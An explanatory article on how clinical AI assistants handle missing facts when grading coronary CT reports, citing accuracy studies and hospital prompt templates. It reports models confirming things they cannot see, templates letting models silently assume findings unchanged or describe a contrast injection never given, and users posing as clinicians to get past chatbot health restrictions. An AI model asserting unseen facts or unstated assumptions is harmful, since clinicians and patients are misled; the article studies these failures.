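# When clinical AI assistants should ask for missing information before classifying a case

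## Chest pain, heart scans and assistants that ask before they answer

A clinical AI assistant is a language model system that helps a clinician or a patient with a clinical task, such as summarizing a record, grading the findings of a scan or suggesting what to do next. It advises but does not treat. Users' cases often lack a fact that the answer depends on. The assistant can ask for the fact or proceed without asking in one of several ways. The choice affects how good the advice is and how long the user waits for it.

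Suppose a radiologist writes a report on a coronary CT angiography (CCTA) scan, which shows the arteries that feed the heart muscle. The report describes a 60% narrowing in one of them. The radiologist pastes the report into an assistant to get a category on the standard grading scale. The report doesn't include the reason for the scan, so the assistant asks whether the patient had stable or acute chest pain instead of returning a category.

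*Secure On-Premise Deployment of Open-Weights Large Language Models in Radiology* (Nowak, Laß and colleagues, 2026) includes the full text of a template for radiologists at University Hospital Bonn in Germany. The template instructs the model to ask for the chest pain context, if the report lacks it, before making a classification or a recommendation. Such a request for missing information is a clarification prompt. This one is also a blocking question, because the radiologist gets no result until someone answers it.

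### From a report to a category to advice

Given a scan report, a language model can correct the grammar, translate the report, put it into plain words for the patient, or pick out the measurements and match them to a published scale. The matching is useful because radiologists still tend to write their CCTA reports as free prose even though a standard scale exists, which is the starting point of *Leveraging GPT-4o for Automated Extraction and Categorization of CAD-RADS Features*. In the Bonn case, the model works from the text of the report, not the images. Unless the hospital has connected it to the patient's record, it can only find out why the patient came in from that text.

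A prompt template is a block of prewritten instructions with a space for the case. The user clicks on it, pastes in the report and sends it all, so every radiologist in the department gives the model the same instructions. The Bonn template for CCTA reports first tells the model to act as an assistant for radiologists, then summarizes the grading rules and explains how to respond. The instruction about stable and acute chest pain is one sentence near the end. In a setup like this, whether the assistant asks depends a good deal on whether someone thought to include that sentence and whether the model follows it.

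The template calls for a classification and a recommendation, which need different facts. The classification uses the system that Cury, Leipsic and Abbara set out with a panel of radiologists and cardiologists in *CAD-RADS™ 2.0* (2022). It grades a patient by the most severe narrowing in any coronary artery, from 0 for clear arteries to 5 for a complete blockage. A narrowing of 60% falls in the 50 to 69% band, which is category 3. The classification describes what is on the scan, so two competent readers with the same images should arrive at the same number without knowing the patient's symptoms.

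Recommending what to do next, whether more tests, drugs, hospital admission or nothing, requires facts from outside the scan. Cury and colleagues give their suggestions in two tables, one for stable and one for acute chest pain, and warn that the suggestions should not replace clinical judgment. They also acknowledge that there are too few randomized trials to settle the best management after a CCTA, so the advice rests partly on expert consensus. The answer to the assistant's question therefore affects the advice, but the radiologist's 60% narrowing is category 3 either way. The Bonn template withholds both the category and the advice.

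### Stable and acute chest pain

"Chest pain" is a loose term. Patients often report pressure, tightness, squeezing or burning, and they may feel it in the shoulder, arm, neck, upper abdomen or jaw. The joint guideline of the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology classifies these symptoms by their history. According to the summary in the College's *2021 AHA/ACC Chest Pain Guideline Perspectives* (2021), pain is acute if it is new or has changed in pattern, intensity or duration, and stable if it is chronic and has consistent triggers, typically exertion or emotional stress.

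Chest pain is classed as acute or stable regardless of how much it hurts. Mild tightness that began yesterday is acute, while strong pain that has come on at the top of the same hill for two years is stable. That stable pain becomes acute if it starts to come on halfway up. *Chest Pain Evaluation* (Buelt, Kennady and Arnold, 2023), which summarizes the guideline for family doctors, cautions that severity is often a poor sign of whether the cause is life-threatening.

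The distinction matters because different things may be happening in the artery. *Coronary Artery Disease-Reporting and Data System 2.0*, by Celeng, Takx and colleagues, describes stable angina, the usual form of stable heart pain, as a mismatch between supply and demand. During exercise, the heart muscle needs more blood than a diseased artery can deliver, and the pain fades with rest. In an acute coronary syndrome, a deposit in the artery wall typically ruptures and a clot forms on it, partly or completely blocking the artery. Acute coronary syndromes include heart attacks and unstable angina, in which the pain can come on at rest but the heart muscle has not died.

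Most chest pain does not come from the heart. Buelt and colleagues report that chest pain accounts for nearly 7 million US emergency department visits a year and about 4 million more visits to outpatient clinics. Clinicians use a sequence of tests to find the minority of dangerous cases without scanning everyone.

### Three tests and their usual order

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. It shows the timing and duration of each electrical phase of the heartbeat, according to the American Stroke Association's *Non-Invasive Tests and Procedures*, and it can help to show that a heart attack has happened or is developing. One well-known sign is ST elevation, a shift in part of the trace. HEXI's *Heart attack*, a page on a University of Oxford site, attributes this shift to a damaged segment of heart muscle. The test takes minutes,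 and the guideline calls for it within 10 minutes of arrival. Some heart attacks leave the ECG normal, so clinicians who still suspect one should consider repeating the test.

A troponin test measures the level of a protein, troponin, in the blood. *Heart Attack*, a page from the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), explains that troponin leaks out of heart muscle cells when they die, so a raised level points to heart muscle injury. The protein can take a few hours to show up, so one early normal result is weak evidence against a heart attack. With the high-sensitivity version of the test, the second sample should be taken one to three hours after the first. Troponin is also normal in unstable angina, so a normal result does not show that acute chest pain is stable. A raised level can have causes other than a heart attack, including kidney disease and a clot in the lungs.

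CCTA shows the coronary arteries themselves. Staff inject a contrast dye into a vein, and a CT scanner takes X-ray images as the dye passes through the arteries. They may first give the patient one drug to slow the heart, which makes the images sharper, and another to widen the arteries, which makes more of the small branches large enough to assess. The images show where the arteries are narrow, roughly by how much, and how much plaque (fatty or calcified deposits) is in their walls. A 60% narrowing does not prove that the heart muscle is short of blood, and clinicians may need a further test to find that out. The scan also does not show when the pain began.

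Patients with acute chest pain first get an ECG, then a troponin test, which is later repeated. Clinicians combine the results with the patient's history and other risk factors in a decision pathway, a set of rules that sorts patients by risk. *Clinical Applications of Cardiac Computed Tomography*, a 2025 review, notes that US guidelines from 2021 and 2025 support such pathways. Patients whose risk of death or a major cardiac event in the next 30 days is below 1% may need no further urgent heart tests. High-risk patients, such as those with new ECG changes or troponin evidence of heart injury, should go to invasive coronary angiography, in which a doctor threads a thin tube to the coronary arteries and injects dye into them. Coronary CT angiography (CCTA) is mainly for intermediate-risk patients whose earlier tests are negative or inconclusive.

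Clinicians evaluate stable chest pain more slowly, usually in a clinic. The patient also has an ECG, but serial troponin tests are for acute chest pain. Clinicians use the patient's age, sex and symptoms to estimate the likelihood of coronary disease. If it is low, testing can wait. If it is intermediate or high and the patient has no known coronary disease, CCTA is a standard next step, with stress imaging as the alternative.

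Patients with acute or stable chest pain may have a CCTA, and a 60% narrowing measures the same in both groups, so the scan alone does not reveal which kind of pain a patient had. The report may contain clues. One that mentions a repeat troponin test probably concerns an acute patient, and one that mentions two years of pain on the stairs probably does not. A report that contains only the findings has no such clues.

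### Why the facts go missing

The doctor who orders a CCTA knows whether the patient is in the emergency department or has waited six weeks for an appointment, but often has no reason to write it down. The request form may give only a few words, such as "chest pain, coronary disease?", which could describe either patient. The radiologist may be able to guess from the ward or the hour, but neither the form nor the guess necessarily ends up in the report.

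A heart scan report does not include the rest of the patient's history. The account of the pain is in the emergency notes or the clinic letter, the troponin results are with the laboratory, and the scan findings are in the radiology system. A radiologist writes mainly for the doctor who requested the scan, who has met the patient and knows why they came. An assistant reading the report lacks that background. It may have even less to go on if the user copies only the findings and leaves out the heading that gives the reason for the scan.

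*What's Up, Doc?* (Paruchuri, Aziz and colleagues, 2025), a study of real conversations between chatbots and people with health questions, notes that patients generally do not give all the necessary details in their first message, partly because they do not always know which details matter. In one example, a person asked how to lower a laboratory value and only later disclosed that a clinician had called it genetic and not something to act on. Someone with a CCTA report could easily do the same by typing in the 60% and asking whether to worry, without mentioning that the pain began occurring at rest last week.

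Some facts are missing because they do not exist yet. If the second troponin sample is still in the laboratory, the assistant cannot get the result by asking for it.

### Answering too early and asking needlessly

An assistant can go wrong by answering before it knows a decision-relevant fact, meaning a fact whose possible values would lead to different results or different care. Failing to ask for such a fact before answering is a missed question. In the Bonn case, the assistant might have assumed, without saying so, that the pain was stable and given sensible-looking advice about preventive drugs and further tests. If the patient was actually in an emergency department with pain that started that morning, the advice would lack the suggestion to consider admission to hospital, which belongs to category 3 only when the pain is acute. The radiologist could not easily notice the omission, because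 the answer would look as complete as a correct one.

The opposite mistake is to ask a question whose answer is already in the case or could not change the result. If the report opens with "new chest pain since 6 a.m., referred from the emergency department", the assistant should not ask whether the pain is stable or acute. Nor should it ask when the radiologist wants only the category, which is 3 either way. Each needless question makes the radiologist stop, find the answer, type it and wait for the result. This is a small annoyance once, but repeated over a day of reading scans, it is a reason to stop using the assistant.

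An assistant that asked about every conceivable gap would never miss a necessary question but would waste a great deal of everyone's time, while one that never asked would be quick but sometimes dangerously wrong. Deciding when to ask takes some judgment about what the missing fact would change, and for whom.

The intended user matters because clinicians and patients differ in what they know and can check. A clinician knows what "stable" means in a guideline, can usually open the record or call the doctor who ordered the scan, and may recognize advice that does not fit. Even so, a radiologist who has never met the patient may not know offhand whether the pain is stable. The patient knows when the pain started but may take "stable" to mean "bearable", so the assistant has to ask in everyday words whether the pain is new or has changed lately. The assistant also cannot always tell which kind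 of user is asking. Paruchuri and colleagues point out that people sometimes pose as clinicians to get around a chatbot's restrictions on health advice.

When an assistant answers a patient too early, there may also be nobody else who sees the answer and could correct it. Whether the pain started this morning affects which table of advice a radiologist reads, but it also affects what a patient alone at home with the report should do in the next few minutes. The American College of Cardiology wants patients to know that acute chest pain is a reason to call 911 for an ambulance.

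## Which missing facts change a heart scan classification or the advice that follows

An assistant has a reason to ask about a missing fact only if the answer could change the classification or the advice. It can check by trying each value the fact could have, keeping the rest of the case the same, and working out the result each time. The fact is decision-relevant if the results differ, and otherwise its absence is harmless.

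Let *k* be the known facts of the case, *x* the missing fact and *f* the rule that turns facts into a result. Then *x* is decision-relevant if *f*(*k*, *x*) takes more than one value across the values of *x* still possible given *k*. Relevance depends on whether *f* produces a category or advice, since a missing fact can change the advice without changing the category. It also depends on *k*, so the same gap may matter in one patient's report but not in another's.

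The test gives only a yes or a no, so it leaves out how likely each value is and how much harm a wrong guess would do. It also needs a rule explicit enough to apply by hand, which much of medicine lacks. CAD-RADS 2.0 suits the test because Cury and colleagues set out a category and a list of next steps for every degree of narrowing. They apply a version of the test themselves when they suggest considering further testing after a moderate narrowing "if this information will change patient management".

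### One category, two lists of next steps

The categories run from 0 to 5 for both stable and acute chest pain. They are interpreted as the extent of artery disease when the pain is stable, but as the estimated likelihood of acute coronary syndrome when it is acute, from "highly unlikely" at category 0 to "very likely" at category 5.

The suggested next steps also differ. The table below summarizes them but leaves out preventive treatment, which is similar for both groups. A functional test checks whether a narrowing deprives the heart muscle of blood, for example by imaging the heart under stress.

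| Category | Worst narrowing | Next steps, stable pain | Next steps, acute pain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | No further heart tests | No further tests for an acute coronary syndrome; if troponin is raised, consider other causes |
| 1 | 1–24% | No further heart tests | As for category 0, plus outpatient follow-up |
| 2 | 25–49% | No further heart tests | As for category 1, but consider admission if suspicion is high, troponin is raised or the plaque is high-risk |
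| 3 | 50–69% | Consider a functional test | Consider admission with a cardiology consultation; consider a functional test |
| 4A | 70–99% in one or two main arteries | Consider invasive angiography or a functional test | Admission with a cardiology consultation; consider invasive angiography or a functional test |
| 4B | At least 50% in the left main artery, or at least 70% in all three main arteries | Invasive angiography | Admission with a cardiology consultation; invasive angiography |
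| 5 | 100% | Consider invasive angiography, a functional test or a test of whether the muscle is still alive | Admission with a cardiology consultation; expedited invasive angiography if the blockage may be new |
| N | Unclear | Further tests may be needed | Further tests for an acute coronary syndrome are needed |

At category 0, the type of pain makes almost no difference. Both groups get reassurance, and several large randomized trials support sending emergency patients home after a negative scan. If troponin is raised, though, the doctor should look for another source of it, since the arteries are clear. The possibilities that Cury and colleagues list include a tear in the aorta, which is an emergency. If a category 0 report omits both the type of pain and the troponin result, the troponin result is more useful to ask for.

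In category 1, the main difference between acute and stable pain is that patients with acute pain get a referral for outpatient follow-up. In category 2, patients with acute pain can often go home with the same referral, but the doctor should consider admitting them if they have a raised troponin, a strongly suspected acute coronary syndrome or a high-risk plaque (one with at least two of four features on the scan, such as spotty calcium). Acute pain therefore makes two or three other facts relevant that would not affect whether a patient with stable pain should be admitted.

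From category 3 upwards, the type of pain affects whether a patient should be admitted to hospital. For the radiologist's 60% narrowing, a functional test is an option for either type of pain, and the advice for acute pain also includes considering admission. At category 4, Cury and colleagues list admission for patients with acute pain, without the word "consider".

The chest pain context, like some other facts from outside the scan, thus changes the advice but not the category number. For example, a patient with stable pain and an 80% narrowing in one artery is in category 4A, and the doctor can consider either invasive angiography or a functional test. Symptoms that persist despite the right drugs favor angiography, because only patients with such symptoms benefit from revascularization, a procedure to reopen or bypass the artery. An assistant that has been told the pain is stable, but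 not whether it persists despite the right drugs, can list both options but can't tell which one fits this patient.

Some patients fit neither list. A surgeon may order a CCTA before a valve operation on someone who has no chest pain, so the answer to "stable or acute?" can be "neither".

### Gaps that change the category

The radiologist's 60% narrowing is category 3 in every coronary artery except the left main, the short trunk that divides into two of the three main arteries. A narrowing of 50% or more there puts the patient in category 4B. If the report does not name the artery, the category could be 3 or 4B, and the advice for a patient with stable pain could range from considering a functional test to going ahead with invasive angiography. To get the category right, an assistant would do better to ask which artery is narrowed than to ask about the pain.

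When narrowings are severe, the category also depends on how many arteries are affected. Suppose a report describes an 80% narrowing in each of two main arteries and does not mention the third. The category is 4A if the third artery is clear, 4B if it is also severely narrowed and 5 if it is completely blocked. If the report describes a complete blockage in any artery, the category is 5 regardless of the state of the left main artery or the number of narrowed arteries.

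Movement, metal or heavy calcium can make part of an artery unreadable. If a readable segment is narrowed by at least 50%, the scan keeps its numbered category and the radiologist adds the letter N to the code. If the worst readable narrowing is less than 50%, the category itself is N, for non-diagnostic, because the unreadable part may contain something worse. A report that describes a 30% narrowing but omits the image quality could therefore be category 2, which calls for no further heart tests in a patient with stable pain, or category N, which may well call for some.

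Unreadable scans (category N) are common. Balaji, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 940 reports from Tampa General Hospital in Florida for *Learning from Textual Radiology Reports*, and 175 of them, nearly 19%, were category N.

Past bypass surgery can lower the category. Cury and colleagues do not count a narrowing if a fully open graft carries blood around it. In one of their examples, a patient has a severe narrowing with a working graft and only mild narrowings elsewhere, and the category is 2. Someone who didn't know about the graft would assign 4A. A stent adds a letter to the code but does not change the number, which depends on how narrow the artery is, whether or not it has a stent.

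The full CAD-RADS code also includes a grade for the total amount of plaque, from P1 (mild) to P4 (extensive). Radiologists can determine this grade from the patient's calcium score, from the number of artery segments that contain plaque, or by eye. A calcium score of 101 to 300, for example, corresponds to P2, although plaque without calcium can raise the grade. If the calcium score is missing, the description of the arteries may still be enough to assign a grade.

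A missing plaque grade leaves the code incomplete but does not change the category number. In categories 1 and 2, it can affect the advice, because a grade of P3 or P4 is a reason for "aggressive" prevention instead of the ordinary kind. From category 3 upwards, aggressive prevention is advised at every plaque grade, so knowing the grade would not change the advice.

Knowing whether the narrowing reduces blood flow would also help with the advice at category 3. Software can estimate this from the CT images as a ratio of pressures called CT-FFR. A value of 0.75 or lower is a reason to consider invasive angiography, and a value above 0.80 is a reason to put it off and adjust the drugs instead. *SCCT/SCAI Consensus Statement Standardizes Use of CT-Derived FFR* (Cardiac Interventions Today, 2026) reports that two professional societies now name stable chest pain and intermediate narrowing as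 the main settings where CT-FFR can help doctors decide about revascularization. If nobody has done the analysis, the assistant should suggest it instead of asking for the result.

### New and old blockages

Category 5 covers both an artery that closed this morning and one that closed years ago. For a patient with acute chest pain, Cury and colleagues suggest admission in either case. If the doctor suspects the blockage is new, they also suggest expedited invasive angiography and revascularization. They make an exception for blockages that the doctor can identify as old from the scan or the patient's history.

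The age of the blockage also changes the urgency without changing the number. A patient with new chest pain may have an old blockage that is not the cause, so an assistant that asks only whether the pain is stable or acute will not learn the blockage's age. Sometimes the scan shows the age. In one of the consensus document's example images, a small spot of calcium further along the artery supports the diagnosis of an old blockage. Otherwise, an earlier scan or a note of a past heart attack might help.

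### How well language models assign the category

An assistant also has to apply the rules to the facts it does have. In the largest test of this, *Large language model-assisted CAD-RADS classification* (Rong, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave three models 2,100 reports from a hospital in Foshan, China, selected to include 300 for each of seven categories. A translator put the findings into English. The short prompt asked for a single category without explaining the rules. DeepSeek-R1 matched the radiologists' category for 82.57% of the reports, ChatGPT-5 for 80.19% and the older ChatGPT-4o for 53.62%. The two radiologists who first read the reports agreed on 99.43%.

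The test set has equal numbers of each category, but severe disease is much rarer in practice, so the overall figures don't estimate everyday accuracy. The tests date from October and November 2025, so newer models may do better.

ChatGPT-5 correctly classified only 42% of the category 4B reports and 52% of the category 5 reports. A common mistake was to put a 4B patient in 4A, which makes invasive angiography one of two options to consider instead of the recommendation. The radiologists reached the right category from the same text, so missing facts do not explain these errors. For example, the reports already included whether the left main artery was narrowed, so ChatGPT-5 would have learned nothing new by asking.

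Some errors were more serious. Of the 900 reports that radiologists put in categories 4A to 5, ChatGPT-5 put 37 in category 3 or lower, and DeepSeek-R1 put 23 there. Thirteen of the 37 patients had invasive angiography within three months, and the results supported the radiologists' higher category in 11 of them. Doctors choose whom to send for angiography, so those 13 may not be typical of all 37.

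Results for the same model vary widely between studies, probably in large part because the prompts differ. *Performance of large language models for CAD-RADS 2.0 classification* (Arnold, Russe and colleagues, 2025) included the rules in the prompt, and GPT-4o assigned the right category to 198 of 200 reports. The reports were synthetic and followed a fixed template, which probably made the task easier. Rong and colleagues cite *ChatGPT vs Gemini*, in which GPT-4o reached 87% with more guidance than they gave it. They think prompting best explains the difference but did not test this. They also cite an experiment in which a few worked examples raised the accuracy of OpenAI's o1 model from 14% to 98%.

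Another way to supply the rules is retrieval, in which software looks up relevant passages in a document and adds them to the prompt. *Retrieval-augmented generation-enhanced large language models for comprehensive CAD-RADS 2.0 categorization* (Kaba, Çubukçu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 320 fully structured reports. ChatGPT-5 with retrieval got 95.9% of the categories and 91.2% of the plaque grades right. It got the full code right for only 82.8% of the reports, because one wrong element makes the whole code wrong. Of the three systems compared, ChatGPT-5 without retrieval did worst on every element.

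Retrieval can supply a rule that the model does not know, but not a fact that the report omits. For example, a model can learn from the consensus document that a 60% narrowing of the left main artery is category 4B, but not whether this patient's 60% narrowing is in that artery.

Alternatively, the model can extract the facts and an ordinary program can apply the rules. In *Leveraging GPT-4o for Automated Extraction and Categorization of CAD-RADS Features*, GPT-4o filled in a structured form with the details of each artery, and a script calculated the category. The category was wrong for 22 of 999 reports. Such a form could also help find missing facts, since a program can check whether the entry for the left main artery is empty before it calculates the category.

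Language models are particularly weak at classifying non-diagnostic scans, which belong in category N. On the Tampa reports, Balaji and colleagues found that GPT-4o and OpenAI's o3 got about 88% or more right in each of categories 0 to 4 but only 42 to 54% in category N. The researchers then had one model organize each report into labeled sections and trained a smaller model to classify the result. This raised accuracy on category N to between 68 and 73%, though the test set was small. The version with the best overall accuracy still put nearly a quarter of the N reports in category 0 or 1. A patient whose report was misclassified this way could be reassured by a scan that had not ruled out serious disease.

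### Models are worse at the advice

In *Application of LLMs in CAD‐RADS Classification and Patient Management*, Tarkowski, Muscogiuri and colleagues gave four models synthetic reports and asked for both a category and the next steps. The models were considerably less accurate on the next steps than on the category. Recommendations varied most for category 3, both across the models and between human specialists. This could be partly because category 3 is the lowest category at which acute pain is a general reason to consider admission, so readers who imagine different patients will give different advice. Limited evidence about how best to treat such patients could also explain the variation.

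The same researchers wrote their prompts from the perspective of either a radiologist or a cardiologist. They measured agreement with the reference categories on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. ChatGPT-4o scored 0.896 with the radiologist prompt and 0.715 with the cardiologist prompt. DeepSeek scored 0.637 and 0.768 respectively, and Claude 3.7 scored 0.997 with both. The user's profession fails the test, since the arteries are the same whoever is asking. It still affected some of the models' categories, and it affected their advice as well.

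*Comparative evaluation of large language models* (Lorusso, Ruscino and colleagues, 2026) found a similar difference in 196 reports from a hospital in Bari, Italy. Four models were 88 to 92% accurate on the category and 48 to 72% accurate on the follow-up advice. The category figures probably overstate how well the models did, because on average across the categories they found only 37 to 55% of the reports that belonged in each one. None of the models added the code letters for stents or bypass grafts, although 12 reports mentioned stents and two mentioned grafts.

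The scoring of the advice is also open to question. Lorusso and colleagues list one kind of follow-up for each category, such as a functional test for category 3, and do not separate stable from acute pain. A model that recommended considering admission in case the pain was acute would have departed from that list, even though the consensus document supports the recommendation.

### The reports that the studies excluded

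High accuracy in these studies is almost no evidence of how a model handles missing information, because the researchers removed most of the gaps beforehand. Rong and colleagues deleted the clinical history from every report and excluded reports that described the narrowings too incompletely to classify. Their prompt offered seven categories, with no option for a non-diagnostic scan and no invitation to ask a question. A model that always guessed when a fact was missing would not score lower on such a test.

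Other groups made similar choices. Lorusso and colleagues removed the clinical history and excluded incomplete reports, and Arnold and colleagues wrote reports that contained everything the classification requires. *Large Language Models for CAD-RADS 2.0 Extraction* (Min, Jin and colleagues, 2025) used 319 synthetic reports in the styles of six South Korean hospitals, with no information about symptoms. The best models got the degree of narrowing right in 94.6% of the reports from the five hospitals whose reports were not used to write the prompt. But that figure excludes non-diagnostic scans, and the figures for plaque exclude reports without a stated calcium score. Such choices are reasonable in a study of whether models can apply the scale, since it is hard to mark an answer when the report does not determine the right one.

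Incomplete reports may nevertheless be more common than complete ones. *Leveraging GPT-4o for Automated Extraction and Categorization of CAD-RADS Features* began with 12,722 reports from a hospital in Guangzhou, China. Removing scans with no significant abnormality left 4,257. The researchers then excluded 3,258 of these, more than three-quarters, because the reports lacked comprehensive findings, described them in too little detail or did not clearly identify the main arteries. GPT-4o's 22 errors were all in the remaining 999 reports.

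## Ways an assistant can respond to a missing fact

When a case lacks a decision-relevant fact, an assistant has roughly six options. For the radiologist whose report describes a 60% narrowing but not the chest pain, they would look like this:

| Response | What the radiologist sees |
|---|---|
| Blocking question | A question about whether the pain was stable or acute, and no result |
| Stated assumption | Category 3, the advice for stable pain, and a line explaining that the assistant assumed stable pain |
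| Conditional answer | Category 3, the advice for stable pain and the advice for acute pain |
| Non-blocking flag | Category 3, with "chest pain context missing" next to the advice |
| Looking the fact up | Category 3 and the advice for acute pain, with a reference to this morning's emergency note |
| Deferral | A message that the doctor who ordered the scan, or a cardiologist, should decide |

An assistant withholds the result both when it asks a blocking question and when it defers. It continues as soon as it has the answer to a blocking question, whereas a deferral leaves the case with a person.

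The assistant can also fill in the fact without mentioning it. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a study of AI agents that research a topic and write a long answer, sorts the agents' replies to vague requests by whether the agent asked a question, stated an assumption and went ahead, or showed no sign of recognizing the gap. An agent that states its assumption may give the same advice as one that overlooks the gap, but the stated assumption lets the user catch a mistake.

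### Blocking questions

An assistant that asks a blocking question waits for the answer before giving a result. If the radiologist has the answer, the assistant can then give one set of advice instead of two, but this adds a round of question and answer. The approach fails if the radiologist guesses to get past the question or gives up on the task. If nobody and no record available at that moment has the answer, the question delays the result without any benefit.

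The Bonn radiologists have four templates for applying guidelines, covering CAD-RADS, PI-RADS (suspicious areas on prostate MRI), the Bosniak classification (fluid-filled masses in the kidney) and the Fleischner Society's advice on lung nodules. Nowak and colleagues print all four templates, each of which tells the model to name in bold any information it needs that the report obviously lacks, and to request it before going on. The model largely has to work out what is "obviously" missing, although the lung nodule template gives examples, such as the nodule's exact size. The CAD-RADS template also tells the model to ask for the chest pain context.

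The model must ask that question whenever the report omits the context, even if the arteries are clear and the answer makes almost no difference to the advice. But the general instruction covers only information needed for "an adequate classification", so it misses facts that change only the advice. For example, the template's summary of the rules lists a raised troponin as a reason to consider admitting a category 2 patient with acute pain, but the template doesn't instruct the model to ask for the troponin result. A radiologist who answers "acute" may therefore get advice that depends on another missing fact. The PI-RADS and Bosniak templates have a similar gap. Both call for recommendations based on the clinical context as well as the category, but neither includes an instruction to ask for that context.

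An assistant could ask more narrowly, requesting a missing fact only when it could change the category. For example, PI-RADS rates suspicious areas of the prostate from 1 to 5 by how likely they are to be significant cancer. One factor is whether the area takes up contrast dye early. In the template's scoring table, this matters only for areas in the outer part of the prostate that score exactly 3 on another type of image, where early uptake raises the category from 3 to 4. For any other area, a question about the dye would be unnecessary. The template gives the model this table but no instruction to check whether a missing fact could change the category before asking for it.

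Contrast dye matters more often for kidney masses. If a mass has a wall that is at least 4 mm thick and takes up the dye, it is in Bosniak class III, which has a roughly 50% risk of cancer. If the report leaves out whether the wall takes up the dye, the model has good reason to ask, and the radiologist can answer by looking at the images again. The question about chest pain is more of a burden because the answer is not on the images.

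Answering an assistant's questions may also make people check its reply less carefully. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock or an apartment, and a simulated assistant that either answered directly or first asked two questions about their preferences. Some of the assistant's answers broke a requirement shown on the participants' screen, for example by proposing installation in two weeks when the limit was one. Participants accepted 52% of these faulty answers unchanged if they had answered questions first, and 39% if they had not. After answering questions, they also spent less time reviewing the assistant's answers, 55 seconds on average instead of 81.

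Participants missed faults more often in a part of the answer that a question had addressed (60%) than elsewhere (43%). They were not clinicians and had little at stake, so the effect may be smaller in radiology. Still, a radiologist who types "acute" and sees advice for acute pain could plausibly fail to notice that one item in it is wrong.

### Stated assumptions

When the assistant states an assumption, the user has an extra line to read but doesn't have to wait. This works well if the assumed value is usually right and a user who knows better is likely to notice the line. It fails if the user skips the line or can't check the assumption.

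The Bonn lung nodule template has the model assume some missing facts and ask about others. The Fleischner guideline recommends follow-up for small nodules found by chance on a CT scan, on a schedule that depends partly on the patient's risk factors for lung cancer, such as smoking. If the report mentions no risk factors, the model must treat them as absent and put the patient in the low-risk group, unless the nodule's appearance or position suggests otherwise. It must also state this assumption in its reply. If the report omits something about the nodule itself, such as its size or whether it is solid, the model must ask.

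The template's own rules provide some justification for treating the two kinds of gap differently. For a single solid nodule, the size can make the difference between no routine follow-up and a scan in three months. The risk group matters less:

- **Below 6 mm:** high-risk patients have the option of a scan at 12 months, and low-risk patients need no routine follow-up.
- **6 to 8 mm:** both groups get a scan at 6 to 12 months. A later scan is recommended for high-risk patients and is something to consider for low-risk patients.
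- **Above 8 mm:** the advice is the same for both groups.

However, when this assumption is wrong, it always leads to too little follow-up, and a report that doesn't mention smoking is poor evidence that the patient doesn't smoke. More seriously, the guideline does not apply to patients with a known cancer or a weakened immune system, whose nodules could be metastases or infections. The template lists these exclusions but includes no instruction to ask about them. If the report omits a patient's earlier cancer, the radiologist could get a reassuring low-risk schedule that doesn't apply to that patient.

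With the Bonn template for follow-up reports, the radiologist supplies the previous report and some notes on what has changed, and the model writes a new report. The template allows the model to assume that earlier findings the notes don't mention are stable, and to describe them as unchanged. If the radiologist forgot to compare a spot on the liver with the earlier scan, the new report might still call it unchanged. The model outlines its plan first, which may alert the radiologist, but the doctor who receives the finished report can't tell which findings the radiologist compared.

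### Conditional answers

A conditional answer avoids both delay and guessing, but the user has to work out which branch applies. It suits a fact that has two or three possible values and that the user can easily check. The number of branches can grow quickly, since *n* missing yes-or-no facts have up to 2<sup>*n*</sup> combinations, but several branches often lead to the same answer. For example, a raised troponin, a high-risk plaque and a strong suspicion of an acute coronary syndrome are each reason enough to consider admitting a category 2 patient with acute pain, so one sentence can cover all eight combinations.

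When experts cannot see the patient, they seem to prefer giving something like a conditional answer over asking a question. Bali, Arakawa and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Knowledge Is Not All You Need*, collected 171 questions from skin cancer patients who were practicing wound care with a voice assistant. Two researchers, one of them a medical professional, wrote a suitable reply to each question using only the conversation text. In 36 replies they described an object so that the patient could identify it, in five they gave a criterion or condition for the patient to check, and in only four they asked for clarification. For example, when a patient asked whether a dressing was the right size, they replied that it should completely cover the wound.

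Language models that received the same questions often confirmed things they could not see, for example that the patient was holding the Vaseline. Explicit instructions not to do this reduced these errors but did not eliminate them. The Bonn templates also rely on the model to follow an instruction, which is a reason for caution about them.

A conditional answer also works only if the user can apply the condition. Bali and colleagues point out that a criterion clear enough for one patient may be hard for another to interpret during an unfamiliar task. A radiologist can understand "if the pain is acute", but a patient would need the condition in everyday words.

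The Bonn lung nodule template forbids conditional answers about risk factors, instructing the model not to "play through different scenarios". This keeps the reply short, but a radiologist who knows the patient smokes has to look up the high-risk schedule or ask for it.

### Non-blocking flags

The Bonn template for structuring CT reports turns a dictated report on the chest and abdomen into a fixed list of 20 anatomical entries. If the dictation doesn't mention an entry, the model inserts the word "MISSING" between exclamation marks, followed by a prompt to confirm that there were no abnormalities. The radiologist gets the whole list at once and can deal with the flags in any order.

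Flags take little effort, but they help only if someone acts on them. A short dictation could easily produce a dozen, and the quickest way to clear them is to confirm "no abnormalities" each time without going back to the images. The flag's wording also suggests that answer. A flag is less informative than a conditional answer because it shows that something is missing but not what difference it would make.

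The same template is less strict about missing details of how the scan was done. If the dictation gives none, one instruction has the model insert a standard sentence that says, in part, that the patient received contrast dye. Another instruction requires the "MISSING" flag for absent information. The two conflict, and a model that follows the first may describe an injection that the patient never had.

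Some grading scales have their own flags for images that nobody can read properly. PI-RADS uses an X in place of the score for an inadequate part of the scan, and CAD-RADS uses the letter N in a similar way. If the radiologist could read the images but forgot to describe them, asking for the description is more useful than assigning an X.

### Looking the fact up, or handing the case over

An assistant that can search the patient's record may not need to ask the user. *EHR-MCP* (2025) describes a system in which a language model uses a list of search tools to request patient data from a hospital's information system. *Initial Insights Into an Institutional Secure Large Language Model* presents record data as a possible way to fill out incomplete requests for MRI scans. The user sees an ordinary answer, ideally with the source and date of the retrieved fact. The hospital does most of the work,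 since it has to connect the systems and control what the assistant can read.

A search can return relevant information but miss a more important fact. *MedBeads* (2026) warns that a model can produce a coherent answer from a partial record, which makes the gap hard to notice. For example, a search for chest pain might return a clinic letter from March that describes two years of stable pain on the stairs. The patient may have come to the emergency department this morning with new pain, but the note is not finished yet. The assistant would then give the advice for stable pain and cite a real letter to support it. Showing the letter's date would give the radiologist a chance to object.

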